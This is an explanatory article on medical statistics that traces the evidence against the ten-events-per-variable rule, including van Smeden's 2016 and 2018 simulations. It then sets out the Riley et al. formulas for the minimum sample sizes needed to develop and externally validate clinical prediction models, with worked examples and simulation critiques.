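# Maarten van Smeden and the Riley et al. minimum sample size criteria for clinical prediction models

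## The ten-events rule and van Smeden's evidence against it, up to 2018

A clinical prediction model is an equation or algorithm that estimates a person's outcome, usually the risk of having or later developing a condition, from several predictors such as age, symptoms and blood pressure. Doctors can use the estimate to decide whom to test or treat. A model built from too few patients gives unreliable estimates. For about two decades, medical researchers usually guarded against this with a rule of thumb that called for at least ten people with the outcome for every variable considered. Methodologists have since replaced the rule with calculated minimum sample sizes, although clinical studies still cite it.

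Maarten van Smeden, whose simulations helped discredit the rule, is a medical statistician and associate professor at UMC Utrecht, where he heads the Julius Center's methodology research programme. He finished his doctorate at Utrecht University in 2016 and published the first of two large studies on the subject that year.

### Prediction models and small samples

Many clinical prediction models are logistic regressions. For a person with predictor values x₁ to x_P, the predicted risk is

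risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_P x_P)))

where each coefficient β expresses how strongly its predictor raises or lowers the risk. Researchers estimate the coefficients from people whose outcomes they already know, normally by maximum likelihood, which selects the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. This step is development (the AI literature calls it training). External validation comes later: researchers apply the finished model to people whose data played no part in its development, and compare the predicted risks with what happened.

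Every data set contains both real and chance patterns. A model with many coefficients built on few patients overfits, meaning that it fits the chance patterns too and so predicts less well for new people. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, illustrated this with a trial of 20,207 injured patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. Their model had 14 predictors, four clinical and ten pure noise. On the full data it had a C statistic of 0.815. The C statistic is the probability that a person with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a person without it; 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. They then drew smaller samples, starting at 200 patients (about 30 deaths), and tested each new model on the same patients they had used to build it. In the small samples the C statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and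 was on average far too high.

Overfitting also makes predicted risks too extreme. The calibration slope measures this. Its ideal value is 1, and a value below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. *Perioperative risk scores* describes a model with a slope below 1 that predicts a risk near 100% where 75% of patients have the outcome, and near 0% where 25% do. Slopes below 1 are common in practice. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, an external validation in low- and middle-income countries, four covid-19 models had slopes between 0.37 and 0.85.

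### Where the rule of ten came from

Events per variable (EPV) is the number of outcome events divided by the number of predictor parameters, meaning the coefficients that researchers consider for the model. A predictor with four categories needs three parameters. If more than half of the participants have the outcome, those without it count as the events. A study with 100 deaths and 8 parameters has an EPV of 12.5, whether 300 patients survived or 3,000.

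The number ten predates the simulations that made it famous. In 1985 the biostatistician Frank Harrell and colleagues recommended the equivalent of 10 to 20 events per variable (EPV) on theoretical grounds. Ten years later Peduzzi, Concato and Feinstein ran simulations for the Cox model, a regression for the time until an event. They wrote that an EPV of 10 "seems most prudent", but admitted that a single boundary was hard to choose.

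The logistic version came from Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues (1996), in *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable*. They took a trial of coronary artery surgery with 673 patients, 252 of whom had died within ten years, and fitted a model with seven predictors. They treated the fitted coefficients as the true values. They then drew artificial samples of 673 patients with 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 deaths per predictor, 500 samples at each level, and refitted the model to each sample. With 2 deaths per predictor, the average coefficient for the number of diseased vessels was 40% too large. With 10 or more, the average bias stayed within about 10%, and they concluded that no major problems occurred.

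That verdict was generous. Even at an EPV of 25, the estimated coefficient for heart failure differed from its true value by more than 100% in over a fifth of the samples. The simulation was also based on one trial and on predictors with only two or three levels, as Peduzzi and colleagues acknowledged. Because every sample had 673 patients, raising the EPV also raised the proportion who died, from 2% at an EPV of 2 to 26% at an EPV of 25, so their effects could not be separated.

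The rule spread regardless, and by April 2023 the 1996 paper had been cited more than 7,900 times (Luijken, Lohmann and colleagues, 2024, *Replicability of simulation studies for the investigation of statistical methods*). Some users have misread the rule. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a cohort study from September 2026, based its recruitment target on the rule but counted ten patients per variable instead of ten events. Only 18 patients had the outcome, so a model with six variables had three events per variable.

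Later simulations gave conflicting results. In *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable*, Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007) found that bias and confidence intervals remained acceptable in many situations with fewer than ten events per variable, and that severe problems occurred mainly between two and four. They judged the rule too strict, at least for analyses that check for adequate control of confounding. Their result is hard to check. Luijken and colleagues tried to rebuild the simulation from its description, but gave up after arriving at 10,176 scenarios for the first experiment instead of the reported 9,328.

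Courvoisier, Combescure and colleagues (2011) came to the opposite view in *Performance of logistic regression modeling*. They found substantial problems above an EPV of 10, especially with large coefficients and strongly correlated predictors, and concluded that no single EPV rule could guarantee accurate estimates. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016) studied Cox models in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*. They resampled a database of over two million general-practice records and found that models with many rare yes-or-no predictors generally needed an EPV of at least 20 to remove bias.

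### The 2016 study: separation

In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) asked why competent simulations of the same method disagreed so much. They simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 data sets each, and examined separately two problems that earlier studies had mixed together.

One was ordinary small-sample bias, the tendency of maximum likelihood to exaggerate coefficients in small samples. Van Smeden and colleagues began by measuring it in scenarios where few other problems could arise. The bias fell as EPV rose, but EPV alone did not determine its size. Stronger true effects increased the bias, and extra patients without the outcome reduced it, although they leave EPV unchanged. The average coefficient was 8.4% too large in one group of scenarios at an EPV of 6 to 10, and 7.8% too large in another at an EPV of 15 to 30. Unlike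 Courvoisier and colleagues, they found no effect of correlation between predictors.

The other problem was separation, which occurs when a predictor or combination of predictors perfectly splits events from non-events. Suppose that in a sample of eight patients, everyone over 70 died and everyone under 70 survived. A larger coefficient for age then always fits the data better, because it moves the predicted risks closer to 0 and 1, so no finite value is best. The software keeps increasing the coefficient until it reaches a limit on the number of steps or the improvement per step falls below a threshold, so the coefficient it reports depends on those settings. Separation is more likely with small samples, many predictors and strong effects.

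Simulation researchers had usually treated separated data sets as a nuisance and thrown them out. Steyerberg, Schemper and Harrell (2011), in *Logistic regression modeling and the number of events per variable*, had already objected that this creates selection bias, since the discarded samples are the ones with the strongest apparent associations. Van Smeden and colleagues showed how much depends on it. In one scenario they used a single continuous predictor, an EPV of 4 and equal numbers of events and non-events, which means eight patients per data set. The true coefficient was log 4, or about 1.39. They analysed this scenario under several rules for recognising and removing separated data sets:

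| Rule for removing data sets | Share removed | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|
| Any coefficient beyond ±log 50, as in Courvoisier and colleagues | 16.6% | 0.19 |
| Tracking of standard errors over repeated refits | 8.1% | 0.57 |
| Software fails to converge, strict tolerance, 25 steps | 6.3% | 0.86 |
| Software fails to converge, default tolerance, 25 steps | 5.1% | 1.67 |
| Software fails to converge, loose tolerance, 25 steps | 0.3% | 17.5 |
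| Software fails to converge, strict tolerance, 50 steps | 0.1% | 41.3 |

Estimates of the same method's bias in the same situation ranged from 0.19 to 41.3. The highest estimates arose because the software reported success on separated data, which left a few enormous coefficients in the average. In scenarios with a binary predictor, discarding the separated data sets also distorted the results, making the apparent bias negative at EPVs of 6 and 8 even though maximum likelihood exaggerates these effects.

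Peduzzi and colleagues excluded samples that failed to converge, 123 of the 500 at an EPV of 2, and Vittinghoff and McCulloch used the same criterion. Their results at low EPV, like those of Courvoisier and colleagues, therefore depend on the exclusion rule as well as on how logistic regression behaves. The three studies also differed in sample sizes, effect sizes and numbers of predictors, and van Smeden and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to these differences.

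They tested a remedy as well, a correction that the statistician David Firth had proposed in 1993. It replaces the log-likelihood, log L(β), with

log L(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

where I(β) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the data reveal about the coefficients. The added term shrinks the estimates towards zero and keeps them finite even when the data separate. No data set has to be thrown out. In the eight-patient scenario the bias fell to 0.01, and it was close to zero in the other scenarios too. As evidence about the old rule this has a limit, since a simulation with Firth's correction reveals little about the uncorrected method that most researchers use.

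Van Smeden and colleagues called the evidence for the rule of ten weak. Their own evidence concerned coefficients, and they stated that they had not studied the accuracy of predictions. A model can predict poorly even if its coefficients are right on average over thousands of samples, because they may still be far off in the one sample that a research team has.

### The 2018 study: accuracy of predictions

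Predictions were the subject of the second simulation study, by van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, in *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*, which appeared online in July 2018 and in print in 2019. They varied six features of the development data:

- EPV, from 3 to 50
- the outcome proportion (the share of people with the outcome), from 1/16 to 1/2
- the number of predictors: 4, 8 or 12
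- the C statistic of the true model: 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85
- the distribution of the predictors and the correlation between them
- the pattern of predictor effects, including cases where half the predictors were noise

All combinations make 4,032 scenarios. For each one they generated 5,000 development data sets, about 20 million in total, and used each of nine strategies to build a model on every data set. Some strategies used plain maximum likelihood or Firth's correction, with or without backward elimination, which drops predictors with high p-values one at a time. The others were ridge regression, the lasso and a simpler shrinkage formula, all of which pull coefficients towards zero. They then tested each model on a large new data set with about 5,000 events. Because the data were simulated, they knew each person's true risk and could measure how far the predicted risk was from it.

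To see what drove this prediction error, they fitted regressions to the simulation results. EPV alone explained 28.5 to 43.2% of the variation in log prediction error, depending on the strategy and the error measure (one table entry is 43.8%). Sample size, outcome proportion and number of predictors together explained 93.5 to 99.2%.

EPV is a combination of these same three quantities, so the gap needs an explanation. With N for sample size, φ for outcome proportion and P for the number of predictors,

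log EPV = log N + log φ − log P

An equation with EPV as its only input therefore gives all three terms equal weight, and a more common outcome has the same effect in it as a larger sample. The fitted weights for the log of the mean squared error under maximum likelihood were −1.06 for log N, +0.94 for log P and +0.36 for log φ. The weight for log φ has the opposite sign from the one EPV implies. At a given sample size, a more common outcome increases the absolute error, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, φ(1 − φ), is largest when φ is one half.

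With 8 predictors, for example, an EPV of 10 requires 160 patients if half of them have the outcome and 1,280 if one in sixteen does. Both studies satisfy the rule of ten, but the fitted equation gives a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 12 percentage points for the first and under 3 for the second. An error of nearly 3 points is still large when the average risk is about 6%.

EPV did better on other measures. It explained 61.6% of the variation in the calibration slope under maximum likelihood, compared with 68.9% for the three quantities together. For the loss in C statistic, the figures were 63.3% and 70.0%. The case against EPV is therefore strongest for prediction error, but van Smeden and colleagues also called its relation to calibration and discrimination mediocre.

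The choice of modelling strategy mattered most in small samples. Shrinkage generally improved predictions, while backward elimination made them worse and still reduced accuracy somewhat at an EPV of 50. Ridge regression had the lowest prediction error but tended to predict risks that were too moderate, with calibration slopes above 1. Firth's correction, which had worked well for coefficients in 2016, pulled the average predicted risk towards 50% at low EPV whenever the outcome proportion was below one half.

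These findings apply to models with 4 to 12 predictors and outcome proportions between 1/16 and 1/2. Van Smeden and colleagues advised against extrapolating far beyond that range, and warned that for very rare outcomes their equations could give sample sizes that lead to unacceptably poor calibration and discrimination. Nobody had yet checked the equations on separate simulations. The nine strategies did not include random forests or other machine-learning methods.

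They proposed that researchers first decide how much prediction error the model's intended use can tolerate, rather than follow a new universal threshold. A model for a risky short-term treatment decision needs more accuracy than one for a low-risk decision over many years. Researchers would then find the sample size that keeps the expected error below the chosen level, either by running the published simulation code for their own situation or by using the fitted equations. In the paper's example, 400 patients, 8 predictors and an outcome proportion of 1/4 give a mean absolute prediction error of 4.5 percentage points with maximum likelihood and 3.8 with ridge regression. The paper gives the EPV as 20, but 100 events divided by 8 predictors is 12.5. The biostatistician Richard Riley commented on a draft, and his own sample size criteria later included the equation for mean absolute error.

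## How the minimum sample size for building a model is calculated, 2018 to 2020

Later in 2018, a group led by Richard Riley, then at Keele University, published a different approach in two parts, under the main title *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*. Part I (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) covers linear regression for continuous outcomes such as lung function. Part II (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2018) covers yes-or-no outcomes and the time until an event. Riley, Kym Snell, Joie Ensor, Danielle Burke, Frank Harrell, Karel Moons and Gary Collins wrote both parts. Van Smeden was not an author of either, although Moons and Collins had also worked with him on the 2018 simulations.

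In March 2020, Riley, Ensor and colleagues combined the two lines of work into one procedure in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, published in the BMJ. Van Smeden is the last author, and according to the contributor statement, he and Riley led the methodology. Riley wrote the drafts. For a yes-or-no outcome, the procedure has four criteria, each with its own formula, and the largest of the four results is the minimum sample size.

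### The shrinkage criterion

Statisticians can correct an overfitted model by multiplying all its coefficients by a number below 1, the shrinkage factor S. They then adjust the intercept so that the average predicted risk still matches the observed proportion of people with the outcome. In Part II, Riley and colleagues give the example of a model for one-year mortality in diabetic patients starting dialysis, built on 394 patients, 84 of whom died. Its shrinkage factor was 0.903, which reduced the coefficient for each year of age from 0.047 to 0.042.

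The correction works worst in small studies, where overfitting is most severe, because researchers must estimate S from the same few patients. If a model looks excellent by chance, the estimated correction is usually too weak. Therefore, Riley and colleagues in the BMJ recommend a sample large enough that the model should need little shrinkage, which they define as an expected S of at least 0.9.

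Their formula starts from an approximation that Hans van Houwelingen and Saskia le Cessie published in 1990:

S = 1 − p / LR

Here p is the number of predictor parameters considered, including any that the researchers later drop. LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits the data than a model without predictors. Adding a parameter unrelated to the outcome raises LR by about 1 on average, so p/LR is roughly the share of the apparent improvement in fit that chance would produce.

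Nobody knows LR before collecting the data, but it depends on the sample size n and on the Cox-Snell R², a measure of overall fit that extends the explained variation of linear regression to other models:

LR = −n ln(1 − R²_app)

The subscript stands for "apparent", meaning that the value comes from the development data. Substituting this into the first equation gives

S = 1 + p / [n ln(1 − R²_app)]

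Overfitting inflates the apparent R². The value to expect in new patients, written simply as R², is about S × R²_app. Replacing R²_app with R²/S and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = p / [(S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)]

With 20 parameters, an R² of 0.1 and S = 0.9, the formula gives 1,698 people. When R² is small and S is 0.9, the formula is close to n = 9p/R². The number of people required therefore doubles if the number of parameters doubles, and roughly doubles if R² is halved.

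The outcome proportion is not in the formula, but it affects the result through R². For a yes-or-no outcome, the Cox-Snell R² cannot reach 1. Its maximum is 0.75 when half the people have the outcome, 0.33 when 5% do and 0.11 when 1% do. A Cox-Snell R² of 0.1 therefore indicates a weaker model when the outcome is common than when it is rare. Nagelkerke's R² divides the Cox-Snell value by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the example, 1,698 people give 8.5 events per variable if 10% have the outcome and 25.5 if 30% do.

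### The other criteria

The simplest criterion concerns the overall risk. A model should at least get the average right, so the 95% confidence interval for the outcome proportion φ should extend no more than 5 percentage points either way:

n = (1.96 / 0.05)² φ(1 − φ)

This gives 385 people when φ is 0.5 and 139 when it is 0.1.

Another criterion limits optimism, the gap between the Nagelkerke R² in the development data and the value to expect in new patients, to 0.05. It holds when

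S ≥ R² / (R² + 0.05 R²_max)

where R²_max is the maximum Cox-Snell value. If the right-hand side exceeds 0.9, researchers put it into the shrinkage formula in place of 0.9. That happens only when the expected Nagelkerke R² is above 0.45, so the criterion affects the sample size only for strong models.

The remaining criterion is van Smeden's contribution, a limit on the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE), the average distance between predicted and true risks. The formula comes from the regressions he and his colleagues fitted to their simulation results:

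n = exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 ln φ + 0.504 ln p − ln MAPE) / 0.544]

With 10 parameters, an outcome proportion of 0.3 and a target of 0.05, the formula gives a minimum sample size of 461 people. Halving the target multiplies the sample size by about 3.6. Unlike the shrinkage formula, this formula does not account for the strength of the model.

For continuous outcomes, the criteria limit shrinkage and optimism in the same way, and also require precise estimates of the average outcome and the residual standard deviation (the typical size of the prediction errors). A 20-parameter model of children's fat-free mass with an expected R² of 0.9 needs 254 participants, though 68 would be enough to control overfitting. Weaker models need more participants. In Part I, Riley and colleagues calculated 918 for a 25-parameter model of lung function in African-American women. Time-to-event models use the same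 shrinkage and optimism formulas and require a precise estimate of the overall risk at a chosen time, such as two years, but have no MAPE criterion.

### Worked examples

The main example in the BMJ is a new model for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that affects about 5% of women in the target population. An earlier model had 13 parameters and a C statistic of 0.71. Researchers want to add biomarkers and ultrasound measurements, for a total of 30 parameters. Riley and colleagues assume that the new model will reach 15% of the maximum R², which is 0.33, so the assumed R² is about 0.05.

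| Criterion | Women needed |
|---|---|
| Overall risk within 5 percentage points | 73 |
| MAPE of at most 0.05 | 544 |
| Optimism in Nagelkerke R² of at most 0.05 | 1,770 |
| Shrinkage factor of at least 0.9 | 5,249 |

The minimum is therefore 5,249 women. About 263 of them would develop pre-eclampsia, which gives 8.75 events per variable. If that is too many women to recruit, the recommended remedy is to consider fewer predictors. With 20 parameters, the minimum falls to 3,500 women.

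The two lowest figures in the table are low because their targets are loose for a rare outcome. A group of 73 women would include about four cases. An average error of 5 percentage points is as large as the average risk, and a model that assigned every woman a risk of 5% could meet that target. With a target of 1 percentage point, the MAPE formula gives about 10,500 women, twice as many as the shrinkage criterion gives. The choice of target can therefore change which criterion determines the sample size, which is easy to miss when only the standard target of 0.05 is used. Both MAPE results are extrapolations, because this example has more parameters and a rarer outcome than any of van Smeden's simulations. The BMJ paper does, however, allow the formula for up to 30 parameters.

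The required EPV can be well above or well below ten. In one example, an existing diagnostic model for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, had a Nagelkerke R² of 0.48 in an external validation. For an extended model with 24 parameters, Riley and colleagues calculated in Part II a minimum of 668 patients, which gives an EPV of only 4.8. The optimism criterion determined this number, as the shrinkage criterion alone required 623. The MAPE criterion was added after Part II, and with its usual target of 0.05 it raises the minimum to about 800.

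The other example is a model that predicts the recurrence of venous thromboembolism (blood clots in the veins) after treatment. The earlier model had a Cox-Snell R² of 0.051, which is 8% of the maximum. (Part II gives 14% because of a sign error in its formula for the maximum, but the error does not change the required sample size.) With 30 parameters, the minimum is 5,143 patients, which gives an EPV of 23.1. A study that followed the rule of ten would have an expected shrinkage factor of 0.79.

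### Choosing R² in advance

Researchers rarely do these calculations by hand. Ensor led the development of pmsampsize, a free program for R and Stata. For a yes-or-no outcome the user enters the number of parameters, the outcome proportion and the expected R², and the program reports the largest of three sample sizes. As its manual, R Documentation's *pmsampsize*, shows, MAPE is not among the three criteria. Van Smeden's formula has a separate web calculator, so researchers who use only pmsampsize skip one of the four steps in the BMJ paper. For the Chagas model they would get 662 patients instead of about 800. (The figure of 668 in Part II comes from a hand calculation with rounded values.)

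The expected R² is the hardest input to supply, because researchers must predict how well a model will perform before they build it. The best source is an earlier model for the same outcome, preferably one that other researchers have validated externally, since its R² then needs no correction for overfitting. Many papers do not report R², but researchers can often work it out from other statistics. For the thromboembolism model, Riley and colleagues obtained the apparent R², 0.056, from its developers. To show how R² can be estimated when it is not reported, they also calculated it from the published C statistic and got 0.052.

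The R² used to calculate the Chagas model's low EPV of 4.8 was uncertain, even though it came from an external validation. That validation had only 138 participants, 24 of them with the disease.

If no earlier model exists, Part II suggests assuming a Nagelkerke R² of 0.15. It suggests 0.5 when the predictors measure the outcome or its causes very directly, for example when smoking status now predicts smoking status in a year. These values are advice to the user, and pmsampsize does not fill them in. With 0.15 and a shrinkage factor of 0.9, the formula gives the following approximate requirements:

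| Outcome proportion | Maximum Cox-Snell R² | People per parameter | EPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 561 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 120 | 12 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 90 | 18 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 80 | 24 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 75 | 37 |

A rule of ten events is about right for an outcome that affects somewhat under 10% of people, but it gives far too small a sample for a common outcome.

Assuming too high an R² makes the calculated sample size too small, so Riley and colleagues advise a conservative value in the BMJ, and Part II warns against raising it to make a small study look adequate. Their own pre-eclampsia example shows how hard it is to judge what counts as conservative. Recent versions of pmsampsize also accept a C statistic and convert it into an R², assuming that the model's scores are normally distributed both in people with the outcome and in those without. For the earlier pre-eclampsia model,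 which had a C statistic of 0.71, this conversion gives an R² of about 0.028, or 9% of the maximum possible R². That raises the minimum sample size from 5,249 women to about 9,400. Using 15%, as the BMJ paper does, therefore already assumes that the new predictors will improve the model considerably.

### Simulation tests of the formulas

The shrinkage formula relies on an approximation, so it can give the wrong sample size even when the R² is correct. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024) tested this formula and the MAPE formula in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*. They simulated models with 12 predictors, seven of them noise, at six C statistics from 0.65 to 0.90 and three outcome proportions. For each combination, they generated 2,000 development data sets of the recommended size, fitted a model to each, and measured its calibration slope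 in 100,000 new people. If the shrinkage formula is right, the slopes should average 0.9.

The samples recommended for an average calibration slope of 0.9 achieved it for models of weak and moderate strength, but were too small for models with a C statistic of about 0.8 or higher. At a C statistic of 0.9, the average slope was 0.82 or lower. To reach a slope of 0.9, samples had to be at least 20% larger at a C statistic of 0.8, 50% larger at 0.85 and 100% larger at 0.9. For strong models, the MAPE formula usually recommended more people than necessary. Changing the correlations between predictors, or making all of them binary, hardly altered the results.

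Pavlou and colleagues also tested the Chagas example, using the C statistic of 0.89 given in the pmsampsize manual. The shrinkage formula recommends about 620 patients. In their simulations, models built on that many patients had an average slope of 0.80, and 52% had a slope below 0.8. Reaching an average of 0.9 took 1,310 patients, or about 9.5 events per variable, which is almost what the old rule required. The approximation in the formula therefore accounts for much of why fewer than five events per variable had seemed to be enough in this example.

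Pavlou, Omar and Ambler explained the error in a follow-up, *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025). The approximation assumes that all patients contribute about equally to the coefficient estimates. A patient with predicted risk π contributes in proportion to π(1 − π), which is largest when π is one half and close to zero when π is near 0 or 1. A strong model spreads its predictions widely, so the contributions become very unequal and the formula underestimates the overfitting. To correct this, they proposed entering a lower C statistic. For 10 predictors and an outcome proportion of 0.1, a C statistic of 0.85 becomes 0.804, which raises the sample size by 42%. At a C statistic of 0.9, the corrected sample is still slightly too small. Riley's group does not appear to have published a direct reply.

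A separate team, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), confirmed the pattern in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*. They compared pmsampsize with simulations of models with 10 predictors, requiring an average slope of at least 0.9 and at most a 20% chance of a slope below 0.8. For an outcome proportion of 5% and a C statistic of 0.70, pmsampsize recommended 3,494 people, somewhat more than the 3,124 they found necessary. For a C statistic of 0.90, it recommended 652, but the simulations showed that 1,095 were needed. In samples of the recommended size, models with high discrimination often produced extreme coefficients and predicted risks close to 0 or 1, much like the separation that van Smeden had studied in 2016.

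Models this strong are common enough for the error to matter. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a systematic review of studies published in July 2020, calculated the minimum sample size for 94 of them and found that 73% had used too few patients. The studies that met the minimum had a median C statistic of 0.84, and some may have met it only because the formula is too lenient in that range.

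An average slope of 0.9 also doesn't guarantee a slope near 0.9 in a single study, especially when the model has few predictors. Pavlou and colleagues simulated models with a C statistic of 0.7 and an outcome proportion of 0.1, where the shrinkage formula is accurate on average. At the sample size that gives an average slope of 0.9, a model with 12 predictors had a 73% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. With 4 predictors the chance was only 54%, because the formula allows a smaller sample when there are fewer parameters, and raising it to 80% took 2.7 times as many people. With about 18 or more predictors, aiming for an 80% chance required a similar sample size to aiming for an average slope of 0.9. Pavlou and colleagues' program, samplesizedev, finds the required sample size by simulation and reports how much performance varies between samples.

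Predictions for individual patients can vary even when the sample is much larger. *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, a case study of cardiovascular disease, found that individuals' predicted risks were highly unstable in models built on 10,000 people or fewer.

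## How many patients are needed to test an existing model, 2021 to 2024

If an external validation has too few participants, its results are too imprecise to use. Overfitting is not a concern, because researchers leave the model's coefficients unchanged. Researchers tested one machine-learning model of pain intensity in chronic low back pain on 53 people. It explained 40% of the variation in pain, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 20% to 60%. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calculated that an interval 10 percentage points wide would require 886 people. Sample size calculations for validation therefore start from the width of the confidence intervals researchers are willing to accept.

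### The rule of 100 events

The older advice for validation again set a minimum number of events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large data set. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. This and similar studies led to a rule of at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve, which plots observed risk against predicted risk.

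Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that 100 events and 100 non-events do not always give precise results. Precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread and on how well the model performs. In two examples from Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, 100 events would give a confidence interval for the calibration slope about 0.27 wide for a model of heart valve failure, but 0.46 wide for a model of deep vein thrombosis.

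### The four criteria for a yes-or-no outcome

The 2021 paper, which van Smeden co-wrote, replaces the rule with four calculations, and the largest result is again the minimum.

The ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) compares the number of people who had the outcome with the number that the model predicted. Its ideal value is 1. Researchers supply the outcome proportion φ that they expect and a target standard error (SE) for the logarithm of the ratio:

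N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

A standard error of 0.051 for the ratio of observed to expected outcomes gives a confidence interval from about 0.9 to 1.1. This takes 385 people if half of them have the outcome and 3,461 if a tenth do. Riley and colleagues do not recommend one width for every model, because a ratio of 1.1 means an error of 5 percentage points when the average risk is 50% and 1 point when it is 10%. Keeping the narrow interval for a rare outcome requires a very large sample. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a paper on ovarian cancer surgery, used a width of 0.2 for a death rate of 2% and arrived at a required sample size of 18,839 patients.

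The calibration slope is the coefficient β in a logistic regression of the new patients' outcomes on the model's predictions:

log odds of the outcome = α + β × log odds of the predicted risk

The 2021 paper aims for an interval 0.2 wide, and the 2024 guide also accepts 0.3. Rearranged, the formula for the sample size is

N = 1 / (SE² × a × v)

where a is the average of p(1 − p), p being a person's true risk, and v is the variance of the predicted log odds, with each person weighted by p(1 − p). To calculate a and v, researchers must specify the distribution of predicted risks in the new population. They must also assume values for α and β, normally 0 and 1. A slope below 1 usually requires fewer people, so assuming 1 is cautious.

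Estimating the slope usually requires the most people because it measures how fast the observed risk rises as the predicted risk rises, whereas O/E compares only totals. If most predictions lie close together, v is small and there is little contrast to measure. If the outcome is rare, most people have a risk near zero, so a is small. Testing the thrombosis model, with an outcome proportion of 0.22, requires 2,407 people, about 529 of them with a thrombosis.

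For the C statistic, the recommended width is 0.1, and researchers supply the expected C statistic and the outcome proportion. The software finds N by iteration. In large samples the answer is close to

N = C(1 − C) × [(1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C)] / [2 × SE² × φ(1 − φ)]

Models often discriminate less well in new patients, so Riley and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with a C statistic 0.05 below the published one.

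Net benefit measures whether acting on a model does more good than harm. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t, then

net benefit = sensitivity × φ − (1 − specificity) × (1 − φ) × t/(1 − t)

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. The factor t/(1 − t) is the weight of a false positive. At a threshold of 8% it is 0.087, so one correctly treated patient outweighs 11 unnecessary treatments. Dividing net benefit by φ gives a standardised version with a maximum of 1. In their examples, Riley and colleagues use a confidence interval 0.2 wide for standardised net benefit, and they say the interval should at least exclude zero, which is the net benefit of treating nobody. Researchers supply the threshold and can calculate the expected sensitivity and specificity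 from the assumed distribution of risks.

### The heart valve example

The paper's main example is a model with ten predictors that estimates the risk of a mechanical heart valve failing within about a year. In the development data, 56 of 3,118 patients (a proportion of 0.018) had a valve failure, and the C statistic was 0.80.

| Measure | Assumed value | Width of 95% interval | People | Events |
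|---|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 1 | 1.0 | 909 | 16 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.2 | 9,835 | 177 |
| Calibration slope | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7,632 | 137 |
| C statistic | 0.80 | 0.1 | 4,252 | 77 |
| C statistic | 0.75 | 0.1 | 5,125 | 92 |
| Standardised net benefit at 8% | 0.34 | 0.2 | 6,443 | 116 |

The minimum is therefore 9,835 people, the number required for the calibration slope. Even a sample of this size gives only a basic check of calibration, because O/E and the slope can both equal 1 while the model is wrong in some ranges of risk. In a simulated validation of this size, the O/E ratios for subgroups were imprecise.

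The ranking in the table depends on the chosen interval widths. If the interval for the slope is 0.3 wide, the slope criterion requires only about 4,370 people, and net benefit determines the minimum. An O/E interval 0.2 wide would require about 21,000 people, more than twice the table's figure for the slope. A net benefit interval just narrow enough to exclude zero would require about 560 people, but only ten of them would have a valve failure, too few to trust the formula.

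### The unknown distribution of risks

Researchers can choose the widths, but they can only guess the distribution of predicted risks before they have the data. Riley and colleagues took theirs from a histogram in the paper that introduced the heart valve model, and then repeated the slope calculation as if they had known less:

| Assumed distribution of the predicted log odds | Implied outcome proportion | People needed |
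|---|---|---|
| Normal, judged by eye from the histogram | 0.05 | 4,555 |
| Normal, with the correct mean and standard deviation | 0.023 | 8,286 |
| Skewed, fitted to the histogram by trial and error | 0.018 | 9,835 |
| Two normal curves derived from the C statistic | 0.018 | 17,049 |

For one model and one target, the required sample size varies almost fourfold depending on the assumed distribution. Riley and colleagues recommend checking that the assumed distribution reproduces the expected outcome proportion. The distribution judged by eye fails this check. The one derived from the C statistic passes, but still gives a far larger sample size than the skewed one. Riley and colleagues attribute this gap to the strong assumptions needed to derive a distribution from a C statistic alone.

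The preferred skewed distribution has a problem too, because it conflicts with the other assumptions behind the figure of 9,835. In a well-calibrated model, the distribution of risks determines the C statistic, and this distribution implies a value of about 0.9 instead of the published 0.80. If the risks are that widely spread and the C statistic is 0.80, the predictions are too extreme and the slope is well below 1.

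Not all researchers check that the average risk in their assumed distribution matches the outcome proportion. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, reported a minimum of 330 participants for an outcome proportion of 9.7%, but the normal distribution assumed in the calculation implies an average risk of about 46%. With the same spread and the correct average, the slope criterion would require about 2.4 times as many participants.

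When researchers have no good information about the distribution of the model's predictions, Riley and colleagues suggest a pilot study, whose participants can count towards the final sample. If the validation data already exist, researchers can mostly avoid this problem by observing the distribution directly and calculating how precise the results will be.

### The BMJ guide and the software

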